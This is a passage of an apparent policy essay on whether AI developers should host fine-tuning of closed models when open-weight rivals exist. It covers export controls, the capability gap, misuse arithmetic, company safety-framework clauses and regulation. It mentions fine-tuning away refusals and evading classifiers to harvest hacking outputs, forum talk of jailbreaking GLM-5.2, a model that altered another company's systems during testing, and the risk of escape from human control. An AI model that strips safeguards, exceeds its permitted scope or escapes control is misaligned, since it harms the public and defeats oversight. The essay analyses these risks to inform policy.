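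A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

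"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes far more than that, but about five similar chips can run GLM-5.2. So the rule may delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but it will do very little to stop someone from running or tuning the current ones for misuse.

Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to people familiar with the matter in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A simple calculation shows what this could do to the gap. If a model trails by $\ell$ months when its weights come out, and the next one follows $R$ months later with the same lag, the average lag is

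$$\ell + \frac{R}{2}$$

because the lag grows by a month every month until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about two months at release. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer, a six-month interval would mean an average lag of five months and a maximum of eight. A twelve-month interval would raise these to eight and fourteen.

Models from other developers would cover some of that time. On 3 December, Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Losing every Chinese model would therefore have roughly doubled the lag on that day. Amazon can easily buy American chips, so export controls can't widen the gap much beyond that unless American companies also stop publishing weights.

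Another cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent it. The Business Times reports that their safeguards are part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and that the chip rule could delay the release until 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing computing power.

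Distillation may also explain why the gap differs by subject. An American official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests that, if so, those outputs would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. That could explain why Kimi K3 matched closed models on general tests but trailed badly on hacking. Other explanations are possible, but this one gives developers another reason to be cautious about hosted tuning. A customer who tuned away a frontier model's refusals and also got past the external classifiers could collect the hacking outputs that open-weight developers lack, and training on them might help close the gap.

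Publishing weights can narrow the gap immediately, but stopping publication widens it only slowly because downloaded models stay in circulation. If every developer stopped today, the lag would grow by just one month each month. One company's withdrawal matters only if it has the best open-weight model. So far, Chinese developers have delayed releases more than they have abandoned them. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called GLM-5.3 the first case they knew of in which a Chinese developer publicly gave safety as its reason for holding back weights.

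Closed developers also affect the gap by delaying the release of finished models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and estimate that Fable was released 114 days after Mythos finished training. Because of such delays, the gap measured from public releases is smaller than the gap between open models and the models closed developers have privately. The delays can also give defenders more time to prepare, but only if the developer lets them use the model before its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

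### A forecast for 3 December 2026

The gap has so many causes that it is hard to predict. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, tried in June to predict it by extending a trend. Dborin measured how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December.

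Dborin did not take the parity date very seriously. He repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, it had grown moderately. Someone could use the same data to predict either parity by Christmas or no change in the lag.

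On the forecast date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change from version to version, so his figure doesn't directly test the forecast. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed that week on the current version of the Intelligence Index, the measure Dborin used, so open-weight models had not caught up there either. The closed models' lead nearly disappeared in October and then returned with the next closed release, a pattern that a straight-line forecast can't capture.

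Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe these swings as cycles in which a closed developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. In the reasoning-model period, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first leader. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

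Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each period. But there have been only three periods, and their measure covers only the time until an open-weight model matches the first leader. By then, closed models have usually improved further. The measure also relies partly on public benchmarks, which developers can train for. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

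Even if the gap is halving, that trend would be a poor basis for deciding months in advance to open a tuning service, because a new approach could restore a wide gap just as the service launched.

### If open-weight models took the lead

Suppose the best open-weight model became more useful for misuse than the tuned closed model, with a 6% chance of success compared with 5%. Without the hosted service, the 300 misusers in the example would succeed 18 times. If the service were available and the host stopped 60% of them, successes would fall by 1.2 if the people it stopped turned to the open model and by 12 if they gave up, so hosted tuning would reduce harm in both cases.

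The 1.2 figure has little to do with monitoring. Without monitoring, the service would prevent three successes, because 300 people would be using a worse tool. Anyone who switches after the host catches them moves to the better tool. So monitoring helps in this case only if being caught makes people give up, or if the host's records help the police find them.

The larger difficulty is that misusers would have to choose a service that was weaker and monitored. Some might, because they lack hardware or don't realise how closely the host watches. But experienced criminals already know about the alternatives. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. If most misusers choose the alternatives, $n$ is small, and a hosted service neither adds nor prevents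 much misuse.

Open-weight models have already overtaken GPT-4.1, and probably o4-mini and GPT-5, so hosted tuning of these closed models may now slightly reduce misuse. The benefit could be larger among honest customers, who can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A host that tests every tuned model can catch this before anyone uses the model. If the host closes its service and those customers tune open-weight models on their own machines, they may never run such a test.

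## Whether other developers' unguarded models justify weaker safeguards

A developer whose hosted model is no better than the best open-weight models might conclude that its safeguards protect nobody, because anyone it turns away for misuse can download an equally good model. It might also reason that, since the safeguards cost money and sometimes reject an honest customer's data, it may as well relax them. Several AI companies accept a version of this argument from futility in their safety policies.

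Suppose a misuser tries three hosts, which stop such people 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three stop this person is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. Adding an equally capable open-weight model, which stops nobody, reduces that chance to zero. Even if each host stopped 99% of misusers, anyone willing to keep looking would still find the open-weight model.

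### When stricter checks still prevent harm

Some misusers don't keep looking. In the earlier formula for added harm, $n$ people would misuse the hosted service, $p_c$ is their chance of success with the tuned closed model, $p_b$ is their chance with the best alternative, and $g$ is the share of stopped misusers who give up. If the host relaxes its checks so that the share it stops falls by $\Delta$, the number of successes rises by

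$$n\Delta[(p_c - p_b) + gp_b]$$

When the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, $p_c - p_b$ is zero, but weaker safeguards still add $n\Delta gp_b$ successes, because some misusers would have given up if stopped. Suppose 300 misusers each have a 5% chance of success on either model, and half of those who are stopped give up. If the host goes from stopping 60% of them to stopping 20%, another 120 get through. Sixty of those would otherwise have given up, and 5% of the 60 succeed, which makes three extra successes.

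If misusers choose the monitored service first, it still reduces harm overall, preventing 4.5 successful misuses with the strict checks and 1.5 with the lax ones. An equally good open-weight model can therefore justify offering hosted tuning without justifying weak safeguards. Relaxing the checks is harmless only if everyone the host stops goes elsewhere.

GovAI doubts that this condition holds. Misusers may not know which model would help them most, and may use a famous one instead. Switching from a closed model to an open-weight one can also take some effort. Even a misuser who has an unguarded model may gain from a second one with different strengths. GovAI wrote this in October 2025. The first two reasons are now weaker for hacking, because criminals discuss GLM-5.2 on their forums and several companies sell access to its successor. Both still apply somewhat to a person who needs to tune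 a very large model.

The futility argument doesn't apply to accidents. A misuser needs only one model, so a second that is just as good may add little risk, but accidents can happen separately on each model, so their risks add up. As GovAI points out, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second like it could double the probability of an escape. Risks also add up when customers unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. If the host stops testing tuned models, those customers' users get worse advice, whether or not GLM-5.3 is available.

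### What company policies allow

OpenAI's version is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to manage the most serious risks from its models. Since April 2025 the framework has covered the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it

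1. judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
2. publicly acknowledges the change, and
3. keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are sensible when the other developer also runs a closed model. But someone running an open-weight model privately can remove all its safeguards, so almost any check on a hosted service counts as "more protective". In that case, the limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

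Other developers' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the competitor clause. When its safety advisers decide whether the safeguards for any launch are good enough, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. Only the competitor clause, however, requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights as changes that can bring an existing model back for review.

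The clause appears to still be in force, though perhaps not for long. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework, rating Astra as the first OpenAI model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

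Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI traces the idea to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. By May 2025, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

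GovAI's October 2025 comparison found clauses of this kind, explicit or implied, at six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks.

| Company | Version GovAI examined | How other developers' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards under the conditions above |
| Anthropic | May 2025 (since replaced) | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
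| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if the harm would not occur without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

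Microsoft and Amazon both host fine-tuning, and Microsoft explicitly names open-weight models, but that doesn't mean either company has relaxed a check because of those models. Google DeepMind's clause is narrower than the others because it concerns security, mainly protecting the weights from theft. In February 2025 the company said that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it dropped that line in September.

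Meta's test gives an odd result when two companies release equally capable models and either would be enough for a terrorist to carry out an attack. Neither model counts as critical, because the attack would happen anyway with the other. GovAI compares this to a worker who spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of the operators liable. A company that had recognised a risk, guarded against it and then removed the safeguard would be in an especially weak position, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

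Such a clause is also hard to apply properly, because a company has to establish how capable the other model is, how good that model's safeguards are and how relaxing its own safeguards would change total risk. GovAI found that none of the policies explains how to do this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was not certain whether the model had passed a threshold, and other companies' models are harder to judge.

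Open-weight models are the easiest to assess, because anyone can download one, test it and find out how quickly its refusals can be removed. A company could still overrate a competing model by trusting published scores, such as DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro. A host that relaxed its checks because of those results would have given misusers access to a more capable model than any they could yet download.

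### A baseline that rises

A company that compares its model with whatever else is available also has to deal with the fact that the comparison keeps moving. Suppose ten releases in a row each add 5% to the level of risk that the previous one left behind. Every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but the total becomes

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times what it was at the start, a rise of 63%. A fixed ceiling of 20% above the starting level would have stopped the fourth release. A developer can even turn the moving comparison to its advantage by dividing one large improvement into ten small ones. A test that looks only at the latest step would reject a 63% jump and pass all ten.

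*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this outcome. A baseline that includes existing models rises with each release, while one without modern AI stays fixed. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what makes their models risky, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is hard to follow once the total includes risk from open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them.

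The compounding happens only if each release adds something. Hosted tuning of GPT-4.1 adds roughly nothing to what people can do with a downloaded model, and ten such services would also add roughly nothing. But developers can't measure additions of 5%. Test scores are often uncertain by several points, and experts badly misjudged the results of the novice laboratory trial. A finding of "no meaningful increase" may mean only that the increase was too small to detect, and ten increases of that size can add up to a large one.

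*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is stricter. It accepts that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be useful, but says developers should not rely on this alone, because so many badly guarded models are already in circulation that almost any model looks acceptable beside them. It prefers to measure how much better people do with a model than with ordinary tools such as internet searches. It objects most to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous open-weight release, which it calls a slippery slope.

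The objection to a moving baseline rests largely on the permanence of open-weight releases, as Raman and colleagues stress. A moving baseline is therefore less dangerous for hosted tuning, where the host can restore its checks. A fixed baseline, such as internet searches alone, could by contrast make a tuned model look dangerous enough to refuse even if anyone could download a better one. Refusing it would then mainly affect honest customers.

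The two baselines suit different decisions. A fixed baseline shows how dangerous a capability is, and so how much care anyone offering it should take, while a moving one shows what a single developer changes by refusing to offer it. OpenAI already uses both. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats more than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI's threshold for concern therefore stays fixed, while the competitor clause in its other framework lets the safeguards vary.

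Raman and colleagues also say that if customers will be able to fine-tune a closed model, testers should fine-tune it too, both to remove its safety filters and to train it on specialised material. Otherwise the host knows how capable its ordinary model is but not $p_c$, which it needs to make a comparison with either baseline.

### When each side uses the other as its baseline

In their framework, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai advise developers to compare an open release with existing tools and closed models. If the release only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get, they consider the added risk minimal.

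If developers judge the risk of their models against what others have already released, safeguards can disappear without anyone recording a large increase in risk. For example, a closed developer might release a well-guarded model. An open-weight developer then publishes an equally capable one and finds that it adds no new capability compared with the closed model. The closed developer then relaxes its own safeguards because an equally capable model is available with none. A capability that was once available only behind classifiers and bans is now available without them from both companies.

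An open-weight developer makes this mistake when it compares capabilities and ignores safeguards. Tse and colleagues partly avoid it by arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can retrain it. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and to periodically review the total risk from successive releases. A closed developer could make the opposite mistake by citing an open-weight model that its own earlier release had helped to justify.

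### Does one developer's restraint affect the others?

A marginal risk calculation treats other developers' behavior as fixed. If every company reasons this way, each can conclude that its own safeguards achieve nothing, even though risk would fall substantially if all of them kept their safeguards. GovAI describes a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard and the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

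The competitor clauses are some evidence that companies influence one another. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and within six months Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published policies with some similar comparison. But sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish how they would manage severe risks, so several of these policies would probably have appeared at about that time anyway. The idea is also simple enough that the companies may have reached it independently.

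After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, GovAI judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

One developer's caution may also encourage caution in others. Four months after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues present this staged release as an example for other open-weight developers. They don't show that Z.ai was copying Anthropic, and Z.ai delayed the release only briefly, so any influence was limited.

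Restraint also slows research and uses computing power, which gives other developers a reason not to join in. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and left its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI did this because of the risks of its own unreleased models. The episode is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but not that it will keep strict safeguards on a model that others have matched.

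A newer case may be more informative. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amazon released the open-weight Ergo a day later, but it must have planned that release well before, and a few days is too short to judge anyone's response. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that how developers build AI matters enormously even when many can build it, because whether people can misuse a system depends on the safeguards around it. That is clearly true of each system, but whether it is true of total risk depends on the other developers, which is the point in dispute.

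A developer's refusal to tune a frontier model can reduce expected harm even if it is unlikely to influence other developers. Suppose the refusal had a 10% chance of persuading an open-weight developer to hold back an equally dangerous model for two months, and that this model would cause losses of $10 million a month. The refusal would then prevent 0.1 × 2 × $10 million, or $2 million, in expected losses, even if it didn't directly stop any misuse. Nobody has measured the real chance, but it is probably close to zero for old models like GPT-4.1, because hardly anyone would notice the refusal.

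### What governments could do

A single developer can't control whether others release open-weight models, but governments can influence this, and commentators disagree about whether they should try to restrict open weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, because people turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, all with less oversight. Countries that can't train their own models also lose one of the few ways they have to adapt AI to local needs.

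Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that people who lose access to hosted tuning go on to tune models privately. Employees' use of banned chatbots at work is also weak evidence of what criminals will do.

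Gomes proposes controlling chips instead, for example with hardware that keeps verifiable records of training runs, under an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This might work for large training runs, but it looks much less promising for fine-tuning because, as Gomes points out, removing a model's refusals takes negligible computing. To catch such tuning, limits on unrecorded computing would have to be low enough to cover gaming computers, and chips already in use lack the necessary features. European rules have a similar gap. According to Gomes, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and the tuning that removes refusals is far too small to count.

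The US government's voluntary reviews of advanced models apparently leave out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks that open-weight models should face the same reviews as closed models and that the government should outlaw any that fail, though he doesn't want to ban open weights in general. He answers the objection that users can strip out the safeguards by saying that fine-tuning can do the same to closed models, and that the risk of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out.

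The reply is only partly right about misuse. A closed model loses its refusals through fine-tuning only if a host agrees to tune it and fails to notice the result. MacCarthy is more convincing about ordinary use, because many people run open-weight models without modifying them. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during security testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, after which nobody could withdraw it, so it would be odd to exempt that version and not 1.1.

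Enforcing a ban is harder. MacCarthy argues that misusers still depend on services that American law can reach, such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. That is a good point about the largest models, since few people could run Kimi K3 without renting a cluster, and a ban would close off many of the places to rent one. A ban would do little about models that fit on a home computer or copies people already have. MacCarthy concedes that the US can't easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and hopes for an agreement with China on narrow technical dangers. He thinks the US would have more leverage if it made safety reviews a condition of selling any model there.

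Governments could instead regulate only hosted tuning, which is much easier because there are few hosts and they keep records. Some honest customers would then move to open-weight models, but their tuning might still be monitored, since Microsoft and Google also host tuning of open-weight models. Gomes recommends this kind of supervised alternative. OpenAI is closing its service, and its remaining customers will have to move in 2027, which will provide some evidence of where such customers go if anyone records it.

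The earlier example with 300 people gives a rough idea of how the two kinds of restriction interact for misusers. Suppose that restricting open weights would cut their chance of success with the best alternative from 2% to 0.5%. The table shows the total number of successes. Where there are two figures, the lower applies if everyone the host stops gives up, and the higher applies if they all turn to the alternative.

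| | Hosted tuning available | Hosted tuning forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights unrestricted | 6 to 9.6 | 6 |
| Open weights restricted | 6 to 6.9 | 1.5 |

Forbidding hosted tuning alone prevents at most 3.6 successes, and restricting open weights alone prevents at most 2.7. Doing both prevents between 4.5 and 8.1. Each restriction prevents more when the other is in place, because misusers can't simply switch to the other kind of model. A government would therefore have more reason to regulate hosted tuning if it managed to keep dangerous open-weight models out of reach. If it left those models unrestricted, regulating hosted tuning would achieve little unless the closed models covered were much more capable than the open-weight ones.
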